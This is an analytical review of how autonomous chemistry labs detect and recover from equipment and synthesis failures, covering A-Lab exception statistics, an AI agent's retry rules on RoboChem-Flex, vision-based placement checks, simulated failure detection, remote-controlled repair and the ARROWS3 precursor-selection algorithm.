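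Fei and colleagues' AlabOS paper lists how many times the A-Lab ran each task and the percentage of those runs that had exceptions. Multiplying the two gives a whole number in every row, allowing for rounding, so the exception counts can be reconstructed.

| Task | Most samples per task | Tasks run | Tasks with an exception | Tasks with an unrecoverable exception | Routines that ask a person for input |
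|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowderDosing (weighing and mixing) | 16 | 333 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Heating (box furnace) | 8 | 403 | 20 | 17 | 2 |
| HeatingWithAtmosphere (tube furnace with controlled gas) | 4 | 27 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| ManualHeating (operators heat the samples) | 8 | 75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RecoverPowder (grinding and collecting the product) | 1 | 2,818 | 118 | 28 | 15 |
| Diffraction | 1 | 2,658 | 126 | 32 | 11 |
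| Ending (asking operators to store the sample) | 1 | 2,574 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| All tasks | | 8,888 | 277 | 84 | 32 |

Of the 8,888 tasks, 277 (3.1%) had an exception. That is close to 3.9%, given that the two records cover different sets of samples. Dividing 277 by the 2,818 samples that reached the grinding step gives about 10%, much further from 3.9%. If 3.9% were a per-sample rate, the A-Lab would have become far less reliable between the two papers, although the earlier one reports improvement.

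Even the 3.1% rate is a little low because it includes 2,574 Ending tasks, in which the software asks somebody to put the sample away and hardly anything can go wrong. Without them, the rate is 4.3%.

These counts also give a more detailed estimate for a campaign of 353 samples. Using the rates for the five tasks that a sample normally goes through, and again assuming independence, about 14% of samples, or 51, would meet an exception. If every furnace rack and dosing batch were full, those 51 samples would come from about 34 stoppages, since one stuck rack holds up eight samples. The number of stoppages matters more to the operators, who would be called out about twice a day, while the number of samples matters more to anyone judging the chemistry, because each of the 51 has an interruption in its history. Both figures are estimates from long-run averages, and the A-Lab paper gives no count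 of exceptions for the 17 days.

Fei and colleagues write that the AlabOS system had made and characterised more than 3,500 samples, but their list contains only 2,658 diffraction tasks, each for one sample. The list probably ends at an earlier date than the total. This should not affect the rates much unless faults were unusually common in the missing months.

### Where exceptions ended the task

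Fei and colleagues calculate a recovery rate for each type of task, the share of tasks with exceptions in which none was unrecoverable. It was 76% for grinding and 75% for diffraction, but only 15% for heating and 0% for dosing. Across all types, 193 of the 277 tasks with exceptions recovered, or about 70%.

The A-Lab team points out that recovery rates are higher for tasks with more handling routines. Grinding and diffraction involve many small movements, so the team had written 15 and 11 routines for them, against two for heating and one for dosing. The team expects recovery in heating and dosing to improve as it adds more. However, the tube-furnace task has no such routine, yet four of the six tube-furnace tasks with exceptions recovered. The kind of fault also differs. Some of the heating and dosing exceptions came from worn hardware, and others from communication errors that had not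 shown up in the soak test, a long trial run before regular use. A routine can do little about a worn part except call somebody, and the team could not write routines for errors it had never seen.

AlabOS also has a simulation mode in which a task runs without its hardware and receives made-up replies. This can reveal a mistake in the task's logic but not a hardware fault such as a worn gripper.

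The tasks with low recovery rates are also those where a failure can affect the most samples. An unrecoverable exception affects one sample in diffraction, but up to eight in heating and 16 in dosing. The 17 heating failures and four dosing failures could therefore have affected up to 200 samples, compared with 60 for all the grinding and diffraction failures. The actual number is lower if some batches were not full, and not every affected sample was necessarily lost. The task failure rates (4.2% for heating and 1.2% for diffraction) understate the difference between the two, because each heating failure can affect eight times as many samples.

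### Noticing a fault and fixing it

The 70% recovery rate in Fei and colleagues' paper counts every exception that a routine inside the task caught, even if the routine only asked a person to fix the problem, so it is not the share of faults that the software fixed. All 32 routines in their list include a request for user input. Some may try the step again first, but the paper does not separate tasks rescued by a retry from tasks rescued by an operator. The four tube-furnace tasks are the most likely to have recovered without a person, since their task definition has no routine that asks for one, but four cases out of 277 are weak evidence.

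Szymanski and colleagues are clearer about the earlier record. They report that a task with an exception stays paused until a user intervenes, so every exception behind the 3.9% needed a person. The record is good evidence that software can detect mechanical faults, stop the right task, alert someone and keep the rest of the laboratory working, but almost no evidence that it can repair those faults, for example by putting a crucible back on its rack.

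An operator who gets a message on Slack does not need to watch the robots all night, and a person looking at a spilled crucible is more likely to make a sensible decision than a fixed script. But the person who clears a fault is also the only check on the repair. AlabOS continues when the operator selects an option, and Fei and colleagues do not describe any step in which the software then tests whether the sample is still the one the recipe called for. They also do not report how long tasks waited for someone to arrive, which could be most of the night for an overnight fault.

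## Newer methods for detecting and recovering from equipment faults

Every exception counted in the A-Lab's 3.9% rate stopped a task until a person came. Newer systems try to avoid or shorten that wait. Some retry automatically. Others use a camera and a trained model to find misplaced objects that raise no error. Still others let a person at a desk fix the fault by controlling the robot's arm.

### Retrying and halting in a flow-chemistry campaign

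A retry helps only if the cause of the failure may be gone by the next attempt. A dropped network connection often comes back, but a retry cannot fix an empty reagent bottle, and each retry on a chemistry platform uses time and starting material. A retry rule therefore needs a limit and a condition that resets the failure count to zero.

La Agente Óptima's campaign on RoboChem-Flex shows how such rules can work in a live laboratory. The reaction uses light and a catalyst to attach a CF₃ group (one carbon and three fluorine atoms) to a molecule. Syringe pumps push the reagents through a reactor under lamps, and an instrument analyses the product stream. Results arrived about once an hour, and the campaign ran unattended overnight, so having a language model read every status message would have been wasteful. The agent instead launched a Python program that ran the experiments in the background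 and woke the agent only when something changed.

Möller and colleagues describe a procedure that amounts to the following steps:

1. RoboBridge, the program that connects the agent to the platform, refuses to start a campaign if another one is active or if the request contradicts the robot's recorded state. A technician must also log in on site and confirm that the vials are in the right places.
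2. The campaign program submits one experiment and checks its status at fixed intervals.
3. If the run fails before the analysis, Óptima either retries it or pauses the campaign so that it can resume later.
4. If the run finishes, the result goes to the optimiser only if the analysis passed and the yield is a finite number.
5. A supervisor program flags every analysis that shows a zero yield or no peak, and halts the campaign after five of these in a row.

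The last rule halts the platform after a long streak of empty results, which suggests a broken instrument more than a poor choice of conditions. A single run with a measurable product resets the count, so an instrument that failed on every second run would never trigger the halt. The rule is also slow. The platform operated for 34 hours over roughly 26 runs, so a fault could waste reagents for about six and a half hours before the halt.

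A lower threshold would stop the waste sooner but cause more false alarms, and even five zero yields in a row may be too low for some campaigns. When people directed the optimisation of the same reaction on the same platform, 27 of their 50 runs gave zero yield. If those zeros had fallen at random, five in a row would turn up in about two out of three such campaigns, even with working equipment. Óptima's campaign had only two zero yields, so a streak of five would have been a much better sign of a fault. The right threshold depends on how often the chemistry fails, which nobody knows at the start.

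The live campaign produced 23 valid runs, and analytical failures spoiled three more. It also stopped for one day and 21 hours while people prepared hardware. The most instructive incident was the first run, which returned a yield of exactly zero although the analysis was marked as passing. The operator asked Óptima to investigate, and the agent retrieved the raw fluorine nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) data and confirmed that the spectrometer had completed its 32 scans. It then found a strong signal at −76.5 parts per million, perhaps from a by-product of the fluorine reagent, but only noise where the product should appear.

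The agent concluded that the zero was real. The strong signal supports this, because it shows that a sample containing fluorine reached a working spectrometer. But a dosing fault could produce the same spectrum. If the pumps had delivered the fluorine reagent but no catalyst, the product would be missing because of the fault rather than the chosen conditions.

Óptima has repaired software faults without help. During a fully computational search for laser molecules, a configuration mismatch interrupted the calculations. The agent found the cause, patched its own code, tested the patch and resumed. On RoboChem-Flex, the operator still made the physical repairs.

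### A camera that checks where the robot put things

A robot arm can finish a movement without reporting an error and still leave a rack of vials half off its holder. *Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories* (Zhou, Veeramani and colleagues, 2025) addresses this kind of fault. The module runs on a small computer carried by a mobile robot at the University of Liverpool. The robot moves samples between a synthesis machine, a grinding station and an X-ray diffractometer.

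LIRA's first function is to prevent bad placements. The robot photographs a printed square marker at each station, and the software uses the image to correct the arm's coordinates. This takes five seconds, fast enough to check the robot's position before every placement. The earlier method, in which the arm located a cube by touch, took about 53 seconds. With a 75-millimetre marker, the average error was 1.02 millimetres, slightly more than the touch method's 0.92 millimetres. In an endurance test with smaller markers, the robot completed 600 pick-ups and insertions over eight hours without a failure.

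After the placement, the arm moves its camera above the rack, takes a picture and sends it to a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) with a fixed question, such as whether the white rack is on its holder properly. The model returns "True" or "False". For "False", it also returns the direction in which the rack is off and whether the robot can correct the error. If the rack is offset sideways or lengthwise, the robot pushes it slightly and takes another picture, repeating this until the model returns "True". If the rack is rotated, the robot pauses and asks for human help.

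After the push, LIRA checks a second picture with the same test that found the fault. Fei and colleagues do not describe such a check for AlabOS. As Zhou and colleagues describe it, LIRA's loop ends only when the model returns "True" or reports an error that the robot cannot correct. If a rack jammed on the edge of its holder, the robot could keep pushing it, so a limit on attempts would be sensible.

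Zhou and colleagues trained the model on pictures from a set of 540, in which people had deliberately shifted or rotated racks and plates. The model got 42.9% of answers right before this training and 97.9% afterwards. A conventional image classifier trained on the same pictures reached 86.3%. The 97.9% is the average of the scores on three questions, which were whether the placement was correct (97.9%), the direction of the error (96.8%) and whether the robot could fix it (98.9%), so it is not the share of pictures for which every answer was right. All the percentages are consistent with a test set of 94 pictures, in which case the trained model made one to three mistakes per question.

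The team then moved racks and plates by hand in 200 further laboratory tests, and LIRA judged 97.5% of the tests correctly. Two of the five errors involved the diffractometer's plate, and the other three involved the rack for an NMR spectrometer, which stands against a cluttered background. Zhou and colleagues also mention trouble with a rack of nearly the same colour as its holder and suggest changing the colour, which would probably help more than using a larger model.

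LIRA was tested on a physical robot, which puts it ahead of most work in this area. However, people staged the errors, so the robot never had to recover from a fault that arose on its own. The 97.5% figure measures how well the model judged images and gives little indication of how often a push corrected a rack's position. A false alarm could create a fault, because the robot would push a rack that was already in the correct position.

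LIRA's ability to correct errors also depends on the instrument. In a second workflow, fixed cameras monitor the racks that feed a mass spectrometer and an NMR spectrometer, where a misplaced rack can make the sampling needle miss its vial or break. LIRA can report a misplaced rack, but Zhou and colleagues considered it impractical for a robot to correct one in such a tight space.

### Training a model on simulated failures

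LIRA covers racks, plates and one instrument door. *LabRobFail* covers a wider range of faults, but only in simulation. It argues that real failures are too expensive and dangerous to collect in large numbers, and instead makes a simulated robot fail by adding random errors to the arm's movements, changing physical properties such as friction and viscosity, and reordering or skipping steps. The resulting dataset contains more than 20,000 recorded attempts at over 70 tasks, with successful and failed attempts paired under the same conditions.

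Many of the faults would raise no error on a real machine. For example, the gripper closes beside a beaker instead of around it, the arm stops just short of a button, or the arm makes a stirring motion without having picked up the glass rod. AlabOS could miss all of these until a later step failed.

The team trained the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B on the recordings, showing it each attempt as a grid of frames from several cameras. In familiar settings, the trained model correctly judged whether an attempt had failed in 90.83% of cases and picked the frame in which the failure occurred in 77.21%. General-purpose models did little better than guessing at whether an attempt had failed, with GPT-5.4 scoring 52.34% and Qwen3-VL-8B without the extra training scoring 59.50%.

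With new objects and new backgrounds, the trained model's detection fell to 71.02%, and its advantage over the untrained version (62.83%) shrank from 31 points to about eight. Its accuracy in finding the right frame fell to 41.41%. Laboratories often change their glassware and rearrange their benches, so these lower figures are probably closer to what a new user would get, and moving from simulated to real images could reduce performance further.

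The test set also contains a far higher proportion of failures than a working laboratory would see. Suppose that 3.9% of tasks fail, as in the A-Lab's record, and that the model classifies both successful and failed tasks correctly 90.83% of the time. Out of 1,000 tasks, it would catch about 35 of the 39 failures but also raise about 88 false alarms, so roughly seven alarms in ten would be false. Operators who get that many false alarms will soon stop reading them. A detector therefore has to be much more accurate to be useful for rare faults than to do well on a balanced test.

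To test recovery, the team connected the model to two existing robot-control programs, OpenVLA and ACT. The model wrote each correction in a standard form, such as an instruction to move the gripper until the beaker is centred and then close it. A fixed dictionary translated this text into arm commands. The simulated robot had 25 attempts at each task.

| Task | Control program | Success without the model | Success with the model |
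|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | OpenVLA | 76% | 84% |
| Place | OpenVLA | 48% | 52% |
| Pour | OpenVLA | 16% | 28% |
| Open drying oven | OpenVLA | 28% | 40% |
| Close drying oven | OpenVLA | 12% | 20% |
| Pick up | ACT | 64% | 68% |
| Place | ACT | 52% | 60% |
| Pour | ACT | 32% | 48% |

The smallest gain, four percentage points, is one attempt out of 25. But all eight combinations improved, which would rarely happen by chance, so the model probably helped, though not by much. If the figures without the model also come from 25 attempts each, which the percentages fit, the robot succeeded in 82 of 200 attempts alone and 100 of 200 with the model. The model would then have turned a net 18 of the 118 failures into successes, or about 15%. *LabRobFail* concludes that reliable recovery in laboratories remains an open problem.

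By design, the model does not correct some faults itself. When an object has fallen or the failure is critical, the prescribed correction is a message telling someone to fix it by hand immediately. This is sensible in a laboratory that handles chemicals, but recovering from a dropped vial still requires a person.

### Repairing a fault by remote control

Wu and colleagues, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the University of Nottingham, assume that someone will have to be called when equipment fails, and try to make that person's job easier. The operator watches live video from a camera on the robot's wrist and steers the arm with a 3D mouse, a knob that can slide, tilt and twist. The further the operator pushes the knob, the faster the arm moves. Buttons open and close the gripper.

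This kind of arm can move in six ways, three in straight lines and three by rotation. Wu and colleagues compared two ways of assigning these movements to the controls. In the coupled mode, the knob controls all six. In the decoupled mode, the knob controls the three straight-line movements and one rotation, and separate keys control the other two rotations. The decoupled mode makes it easier to lift a vial straight up, because a person doing this with a six-way knob will usually tilt the vial a little as well.

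The three staged faults differed in difficulty. Finishing an interrupted vial transfer requires movement in only two directions. Fetching and placing a missing vial holder requires movement along all three axes and one rotation. Picking up a dropped vial requires all three axes and all three rotations, because the arm has to approach it at an angle. A trial counted as successful only if the operator finished the task without causing a collision, overextending the arm, leaving the permitted workspace, or pushing hard enough to trigger the robot's force-protection stop.

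Six people with little experience of remote control carried out 86 trials, half in each mode. They succeeded in 70.5% of trials with the coupled controls and 80.4% with the decoupled ones. The decoupled mode was also faster by an average of 25.6 seconds (95% confidence interval about 14 to 37 seconds).

The difference in speed is more convincing than the difference in success. Wu and colleagues compared each person's average times with a rank test, which gave p = 0.031. This is the lowest value the test can give with six people, and it means that all six were faster in the decoupled mode. However, the times exclude failed trials. The success rates differ by about ten percentage points between two groups of 43 trials, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

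The success rates for the separate faults are also inconsistent. Wu and colleagues report a rise from 71% to 86% for the interrupted transfer, and increases of 6% and 22% for the missing holder and the dropped vial. If these are all percentage points, the average gain should be about 14, not ten. Some of them may be relative increases. The decoupled mode still had a higher success rate for each fault, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

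A second study tested whether it helps to show operators a good route. Eight people used the decoupled controls to steer the arm around obstacles and line up two markers. After six attempts without guidance, they watched demonstrations of a direct route and a longer one split into simple moves, and imitated each three times. Average time fell from 77 seconds without guidance to 39 seconds with the longer route and 43 with the direct one.

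Practice probably explains part of this, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, because every guided attempt came after the unguided ones. Fewer than half of the first two attempts succeeded, but all the participants succeeded on their sixth, before they had seen any route. A fairer design would have had half of the participants start with guidance. The poor start matters to laboratories because a night-shift operator who has never steered the arm is more likely than not to fail on the first try. Failures here include collisions, so trying to recover a dropped vial can break an instrument. Six practice runs seem to be enough to avoid most of these failures, at least for a simple task.

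Wu and colleagues also measured how close the arm came to hitting itself, and to positions where a small gripper movement requires very large joint movements. Both risks rose while operators reached for the dropped vial. The team calculated these measures afterwards, so the operators had no warning during the trials. A reset button returns the arm to a neutral position, but the software doesn't check for obstacles on the way.

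In a separate demonstration, an operator used the arm to clean up a simulated spill, sort glassware, throw away sharp waste and wipe a whiteboard. This shows how much a person can do through one arm, but Wu and colleagues present it as an illustration and give no success rate. They also note that their small group was mostly novices and that the staged faults were simpler than real ones. The system doesn't diagnose faults by itself, so something else has to detect a problem such as a dropped vial.

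### Comparing what the methods detect and repair

| Method | What it can detect | What it can repair | When it needs a person | How its developers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Óptima's rules on RoboChem-Flex | Failed runs, zero yields, missing peaks | Repeats a failed run | When the campaign pauses or halts, and for physical repairs | One live campaign |
| LIRA | Misplaced racks and plates, the state of an instrument door | Pushes a shifted rack or plate into place | For rotated racks and those in tight spaces | Physical robot, staged errors |
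| *LabRobFail* model | Eleven kinds of fault, including missed grips and skipped steps | Repeats or adjusts an arm movement | When an object has fallen or the failure is critical | Simulation |
| Remote control | Only what the operator sees | Finishes a transfer, replaces a holder, picks up a vial | Always | Physical robot, staged faults |

These methods would work better together. If a vial slips out of the gripper on the way to an instrument, for example, Óptima's rules might detect only that the run failed, and a retry would be pointless because the vial is still on the bench. The model from the *LabRobFail* project is designed to recognise a dropped object, but it responds by calling a person. With remote control, that person could retrieve the vial from home, provided that the laboratory allows it and the arm can reach. The papers describe no system that combines these steps, and the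 detection model has been tested only on simulated images.

Even a successful repair would restore the vial's position but not necessarily its contents. LIRA's second photograph shows that a rack is back on its holder but cannot show whether a few drops splashed from one vial into the next. Wu and colleagues count a dropped vial as recovered when it reaches its holder, but a chemist would still have to weigh the vial, discard the sample or repeat the run.

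Liquid-handling faults are even harder to catch with these tools. If a pump delivers half the intended catalyst, the arm still moves correctly, every rack is in place, and a wrist camera shows nothing unusual. The yield will probably be low but not zero, so Óptima's supervisor has no reason to flag it.

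## How the A-Lab responded when a synthesis failed

About 70% of the 353 recipes in the A-Lab's 17-day campaign failed to produce their target. In most of these runs, the robots weighed, mixed and heated the powders as instructed, but the crucible contained the wrong compounds. A person had to clear a jammed gripper, but software selected the response to a failed synthesis, so the A-Lab could try to recover without help.

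### The first five recipes

For each target, the software began with up to five recipes based on the literature. Szymanski and colleagues give the example of MgNi(PO₃)₄, a magnesium nickel phosphate. The first recipe combined MgO, NiO and NH₄H₂PO₄, the most common sources of magnesium, nickel and phosphorus in published syntheses. The other four came from the similarity model, which scores known materials from −1 to 1 by their similarity to the target. The closest match, a barium magnesium phosphate, scored 0.901. The fifth recipe was based on Y₂MoO₆, which scored 0.425 and contains no magnesium, nickel or phosphorus.

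The five recipes were similar. Each mixed an oxide, carbonate or hydroxide of each metal with one of two ammonium phosphates, and all five had the same averaged temperature, 900 °C. The A-Lab's records show that MgCO₃ turns into MgO and Ni(OH)₂ into NiO by 700 °C, so some of these recipes may have been practically the same mixture by the time the target could form.

The A-Lab's 50% threshold suits a quick survey of many compounds, but a sample that was almost half by-products could end the search. When no literature recipe passed, an algorithm called ARROWS3 (Autonomous Reaction Route Optimization with Solid-State Synthesis) took over.

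### How ARROWS3 chooses the next recipe

ARROWS3 relies on two ideas about how solids react. The first is that solids usually react two at a time, because atoms move slowly through a solid and reactions start where two grains touch. The second is that a reaction tends to go faster when it releases more energy, so the final step that forms the target needs to release a lot of energy itself.

The algorithm takes its energies from the Materials Project, a public database of computed materials. If G is the free energy, the driving force at the start is

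ΔG = G(target) − G(starting powders).

Once the powders have turned into intermediates, the compounds that form along the way, the remaining driving force is

ΔG′ = G(target) − G(intermediates).

A more negative reaction energy means a stronger driving force towards the target. The precursors and the target fix the total energy released, so any energy released in forming a very stable intermediate is no longer available for the last step. *Autonomous and dynamic precursor selection for solid-state materials synthesis* (Szymanski, Nevatia and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to make LiTiOPO₄ in which the driving force fell from 58 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom to 6 meV per atom after the powders were heated at 400 °C.

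In the A-Lab, the algorithm worked as follows:

1. It reran the failed set of powders 300 °C below the original temperature, then in steps of 100 °C up to that temperature.
2. It compared the XRD results and inferred which pairs of solids had reacted, and in which temperature range.
3. It stored each reaction in a database that served all the targets.
4. It skipped the higher temperatures for any set whose low-temperature products matched those of a set that had already failed. If the database already predicted the same products, it skipped the set entirely.
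5. Among the remaining sets, it preferred those that should avoid the unhelpful reactions and keep a large energy release for the last step.
6. It stopped when a sample passed 50% or when no untested route was left.

By the end of the campaign the database had 88 entries. Ten record pairs that did not react, and 13 record a single powder decomposing or oxidising in air.

Step 4 can save a lot of furnace time. For CaTiNiP₂O₉, the available powders allowed 18 combinations at four temperatures, or 72 possible runs. The database already included the reaction that turns Ca(OH)₂ into CaO below 700 °C, so the algorithm dropped every set containing Ca(OH)₂, which left 48 runs. The A-Lab then found that all the remaining sets led to one of two groups of intermediates, and neither group reacted any further in four hours. Szymanski and colleagues estimate that skipping runs reduced the search by up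 to 80% for some targets.

Skipping also carries a risk because it assumes that two samples with the same phases will behave the same way afterwards, even though they can differ in grain size and glassy material. Szymanski and colleagues accept that the pairwise rule can break down when something melts and that overlapping XRD peaks can hide a reaction, but they expect the algorithm to keep working, though less efficiently. That seems right when the software overlooks a reaction, but misidentifying one could do more damage, since a false match would rule out a good route before anybody had tried it.

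### CaFe₂P₂O₉, which a new combination of powders rescued

The A-Lab first tried four sets of powders for CaFe₂P₂O₉ at 1,100 °C. The powders probably melted, and the products were glassy and contained little of the target. ARROWS3 had the lab retry all four sets at 800 °C, then proposed two more.

| Set | Calcium source | Iron source | Phosphate source | Found at 800 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | CaCO₃ | Fe₂O₃ | (NH₄)₂HPO₄ | Ca₃(PO₄)₂ and FePO₄ |
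| B | CaO | Fe₂O₃ | (NH₄)₂HPO₄ | Ca₃(PO₄)₂ and FePO₄ |
| C | Ca(OH)₂ | Fe₂O₃ | (NH₄)₂HPO₄ | Ca₃(PO₄)₂ and FePO₄ |
| D | CaO | Fe₃O₄ | NH₄H₂PO₄ | Ca₃(PO₄)₂ and FePO₄ |
| E | CaO | Fe₂O₃ | NH₄H₂PO₄ | Much the same as A to D |
| F | CaO | Fe₃O₄ | (NH₄)₂HPO₄ | Peaks that matched no known phase |

The first four precursor sets all formed Ca₃(PO₄)₂ and FePO₄, and forming the target from these two compounds would release only 8 meV per atom. The algorithm therefore looked for sets that might avoid FePO₄. Sets E and F were candidates because the A-Lab had not yet tested their particular pairings of iron oxide and phosphate.

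Precursor set E followed the old route. The software could not identify the XRD pattern from set F, so the algorithm treated F as a separate route, and the A-Lab heated both sets to 900 °C. E hardly changed, but F now contained CaFe₃P₃O₁₃. The reaction of this compound with the leftover calcium oxide (2 CaFe₃P₃O₁₃ + CaO → 3 CaFe₂P₂O₉) releases 77 meV per atom, nearly ten times as much as the old route. At 1,000 °C, F gave a product that was 75% CaFe₂P₂O₉, the target, and the A-Lab stopped after 13 runs.

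This is the best example of the A-Lab recovering from a chemical failure by itself, but the algorithm did not predict the useful intermediate. Its records contained no evidence against two untested combinations, and one of them worked. This is a sensible way to search, and a chemist might have done the same.

The comparison between the routes is also incomplete, because Szymanski and colleagues report no run of sets A to E at 1,000 °C. Sets A to D had melted at 1,100 °C and E had stalled at 900 °C, so some of the improvement may have come from heating at 1,000 °C rather than from the new intermediate. It is also a little odd that F behaved differently from B, because the A-Lab's database has Fe₃O₄ turning into Fe₂O₃ by 600 °C, which would make the two mixtures identical unless the phosphate reacted with the iron first. Running B and F again would have shown whether the difference was reproducible,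 but the supplement describes no repeat.

### BaGdCrFeO₆, which the A-Lab gave up on

For BaGdCrFeO₆, the A-Lab began with four precursor sets at 1,000 °C, none of which gave the target. The sets differed in their barium source and, in one case, their iron oxide. The two with barium carbonate gave mostly BaCrO₄, while those with BaO and BaO₂ gave more GdCrO₃ and only a little BaCrO₄.

At 700 °C, the carbonate sets had already formed BaCrO₄, while the other two sets were mostly unreacted powder with a small amount of BaCrO₄. The algorithm inferred that all three barium sources react with chromium oxide at or below 700 °C. It then selected the one remaining source, Ba(OH)₂, which again produced large amounts of BaCrO₄.

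That left two routes, one with a lot of early BaCrO₄ and one with little. The algorithm ran one set from each route at 800 °C. Both products resembled those from 1,000 °C, so it skipped 900 °C, had nothing left to try and marked the target as failed after 11 runs in total. The supplement swaps the two sets in its description of the 800 °C products, presumably by mistake.

By its own rules, the A-Lab was right to give up on this target. But every reaction that makes BaCrO₄ takes up oxygen from the air, so a chemist would probably have considered heating the powders in a gas with less oxygen. The algorithm did not have that option, because the campaign's four box furnaces heated samples in air. However, Szymanski and colleagues suspect that the calculation behind this target was wrong, in which case the compound may not be stable and no recipe would have worked. The A-Lab had no way to tell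 whether a synthesis failed because of the recipe or because the target could not be made.

### How much the algorithm added

The A-Lab was originally reported to have made 41 of 58 targets. *Author Correction*, by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, removed one target and reclassified four as inconclusive, leaving 36 of 57, or 63%. The corrected paper attributes 30 of those 36 successes to recipes from the literature.

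ARROWS3 rescued six of the 23 targets (26%) that remained after excluding the 30 literature successes and the four inconclusive targets. Without the algorithm, the success rate would have been 53%.

Other parts of the paper support this figure. Szymanski and colleagues write that active learning, the stage that ARROWS3 runs, improved the yield for nine targets, six of which had shown no yield with the literature recipes. Those six match the difference between 36 and 30. The chart of outcomes lists 36 targets as made, four as inconclusive and 17 as not made, and adding the six to the 17 not made also gives 23.

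The chart is less clear about how many targets ARROWS3 worked on. According to its caption, diagonal stripes mark the targets optimised by active learning, and the A-Lab tried all the others with literature recipes only. If the stripes mark only the nine improved targets, the caption is wrong, because ARROWS3 also worked on BaGdCrFeO₆ and CaTiNiP₂O₉ without success. So 23 is the number of targets that still needed a successful recipe, and the paper doesn't give an exact count of those that ARROWS3 worked on.

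Five literature recipes for each of the 57 targets would account for 285 of the 353 runs, so ARROWS3 must have used at least 68. That is at least 11 runs for each additional target, although some of them went into improving the other three. The literature recipes needed at most 9.5 runs per successful target, but they also had the easy targets, since ARROWS3 worked on the ones where they had failed.

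The diagnostic runs at lower temperatures also make the 30% success rate per recipe hard to interpret, because they seldom yield much of the target. In the CaFe₂P₂O₉ search, eight of the 13 runs were at 800 or 900 °C. A laboratory that investigated its failures more thoroughly would have a lower success rate per recipe, even if it made more targets.

The campaign had no control group in which the 23 difficult targets got the same number of extra runs with randomly chosen powders and temperatures. It is therefore not possible to tell how many of the six rescues came from the algorithm's choices and how many from the extra runs alone.

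### Why 17 targets failed

Szymanski and colleagues attribute the 17 failures to the following causes.

| Cause | Targets | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Slow reactions | 11 | More heat, more time, better mixing or regrinding |
| A starting powder evaporated | 1 | Powders that capture the phosphate early |
| The product turned glassy | 1 | No remedy tested |
| The calculated stability was probably wrong | 3 | Better calculations |
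| The target was only metastable | 1 | No remedy tested |

ARROWS3 could choose different starting powders from a list of simple compounds that are stable in air, and it could lower the temperature. It could not raise the temperature above the original, extend the four-hour hold, regrind a sample or heat it in a different gas. Most of the possible remedies in the table were therefore unavailable, however good its information about the reactions was.

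Evaporation was the main exception. Ammonium phosphates break down and evaporate above 450 °C unless something captures the phosphate first. Electron microscopy of a failed CaCr₂P₂O₉ sample showed a phosphorus-to-metal ratio of 0.37 instead of the expected 0.66, so more than two-fifths of the phosphorus was gone. Manganese oxides avoid this because they react with the phosphate below 500 °C. With enough data on such pairs, the algorithm could learn to prefer them. However, it identified phases by XRD and did not measure how much of each element was left, so a person had to measure the loss.

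The three errors in the calculations are useful to the people who maintain the Materials Project database. Every attempt to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ produced LaMnO₃ instead. The database lists LaMnO₃ as unstable by 120 meV per atom, but many chemists have made it, so the calculation is almost certainly wrong. For YbMoO₄, the team traced the error to a poor approximation of ytterbium's inner electrons.

The explanation for the metastable target, Ta₄PbO₁₁, is less convincing. Szymanski and colleagues write that the A-Lab "predictably" failed to make this compound, which would release energy by turning into something else. But seven of the 57 targets were metastable according to the calculations, and the other six were all classed as made or inconclusive, while 16 of the 50 supposedly stable targets failed. The supplement also cites an earlier report by other chemists who had made Ta₄PbO₁₁ and determined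 its structure.

### Reheating and regrinding by hand

The team tested the largest explanation, slow reactions, by picking one recipe for each of the 11 targets and giving it more heat or more time. For six targets, they prepared the mixture again and heated it 100 or 200 °C hotter. For the other five, already at 1,000 °C or above, they ground the old product by hand in a mortar, milled it with ethanol and zirconia balls for ten minutes, and heated it again. Szymanski and colleagues report these results:

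| Target | Driving force left (meV per atom) | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ca₂Ti₃O₈ | 7 | Reground, reheated for a day | No obvious change |
| KMg₃V₃CuO₁₂ | 7 | Heated 200 °C hotter | No obvious change |
| Na₃V₃Cr₂O₁₂ | 8 | Heated 200 °C hotter | No obvious change |
| Mg₃NiO₄ | 11 | Reground, reheated for 4 hours | Pure target |
| Y₃Ga₃In₂O₁₂ | 12 | Heated 100 °C hotter | Pure target |
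| Ca₂Sn₃O₈ | 18 | Reground, reheated for 4 hours | No obvious change |
| V₃AgO₈ | 33 | Heated 200 °C hotter | No obvious change |
| CaTiNiP₂O₉ | 35 | Reground, reheated for a day | No obvious change |
| CuAg₂P₂O₇ | 43 | Heated 100 °C hotter | No obvious change |
| Ca₃Ti₃Cr₂O₁₂ | 48 | Reground, reheated for 4 hours | No obvious change |
| Ba₄InSbO₈ | 50 | Heated 100 °C hotter | No target detected |

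Two of the 11 treatments worked. The treatments were mild by the standards of solid-state chemistry, so the nine failures do not rule out slow reactions, but they are weak evidence for them. If a weak driving force were the main obstacle, the targets with driving forces of 43 to 50 meV per atom should have been the easiest to rescue, but the two successes had values of 11 and 12 meV per atom. Slow kinetics is a reasonable guess for the other nine, but the team has not shown it is the cause.

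The two rescues raise the success rate to 38 of 57, or 67%. Szymanski and colleagues write that the A-Lab could have reached this figure with only minor changes to its decision-making. That holds for Y₃Ga₃In₂O₁₂, which needed a furnace setting 100 °C higher, but Mg₃NiO₄ also needed grinding between two heatings, a step the team lists among the system modifications still to be made. The paper's highest figure, 70% (38 of 54), also excludes the three targets with suspect calculations. This is what the laboratory might achieve with changes to its targets and procedures, while the autonomous campaign achieved 63%.

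### Tests and extensions of ARROWS3

The experiment that comes closest to the missing control group was published a month before the A-Lab paper. Szymanski and colleagues combined common powders in 47 ways to make the superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₆.₅, known as YBCO, and heated each mixture at four temperatures. They held the mixtures at temperature for only four hours to make the task hard. Only ten of the 188 runs gave YBCO without detectable impurities. Because they knew every result, they could replay the search with different algorithms and count how many runs each one needed to find all ten.

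ARROWS3 needed 87 runs. Bayesian optimisation needed 164 on average, and a genetic algorithm, which mixes and mutates the best recipes so far, needed 167. Random picking would need about 172, so the two general-purpose methods were only slightly better than chance.

The other methods did worse partly because the team described each powder to them as a separate yes-or-no entry, so BaO looked no more like BaO₂ than like CuO. A method given some chemical information about the powders might have done better, although the team notes that no universal way of encoding crystalline compounds exists. The test is therefore good evidence that chemical knowledge helps, but weaker evidence that ARROWS3 is the best way to use it.

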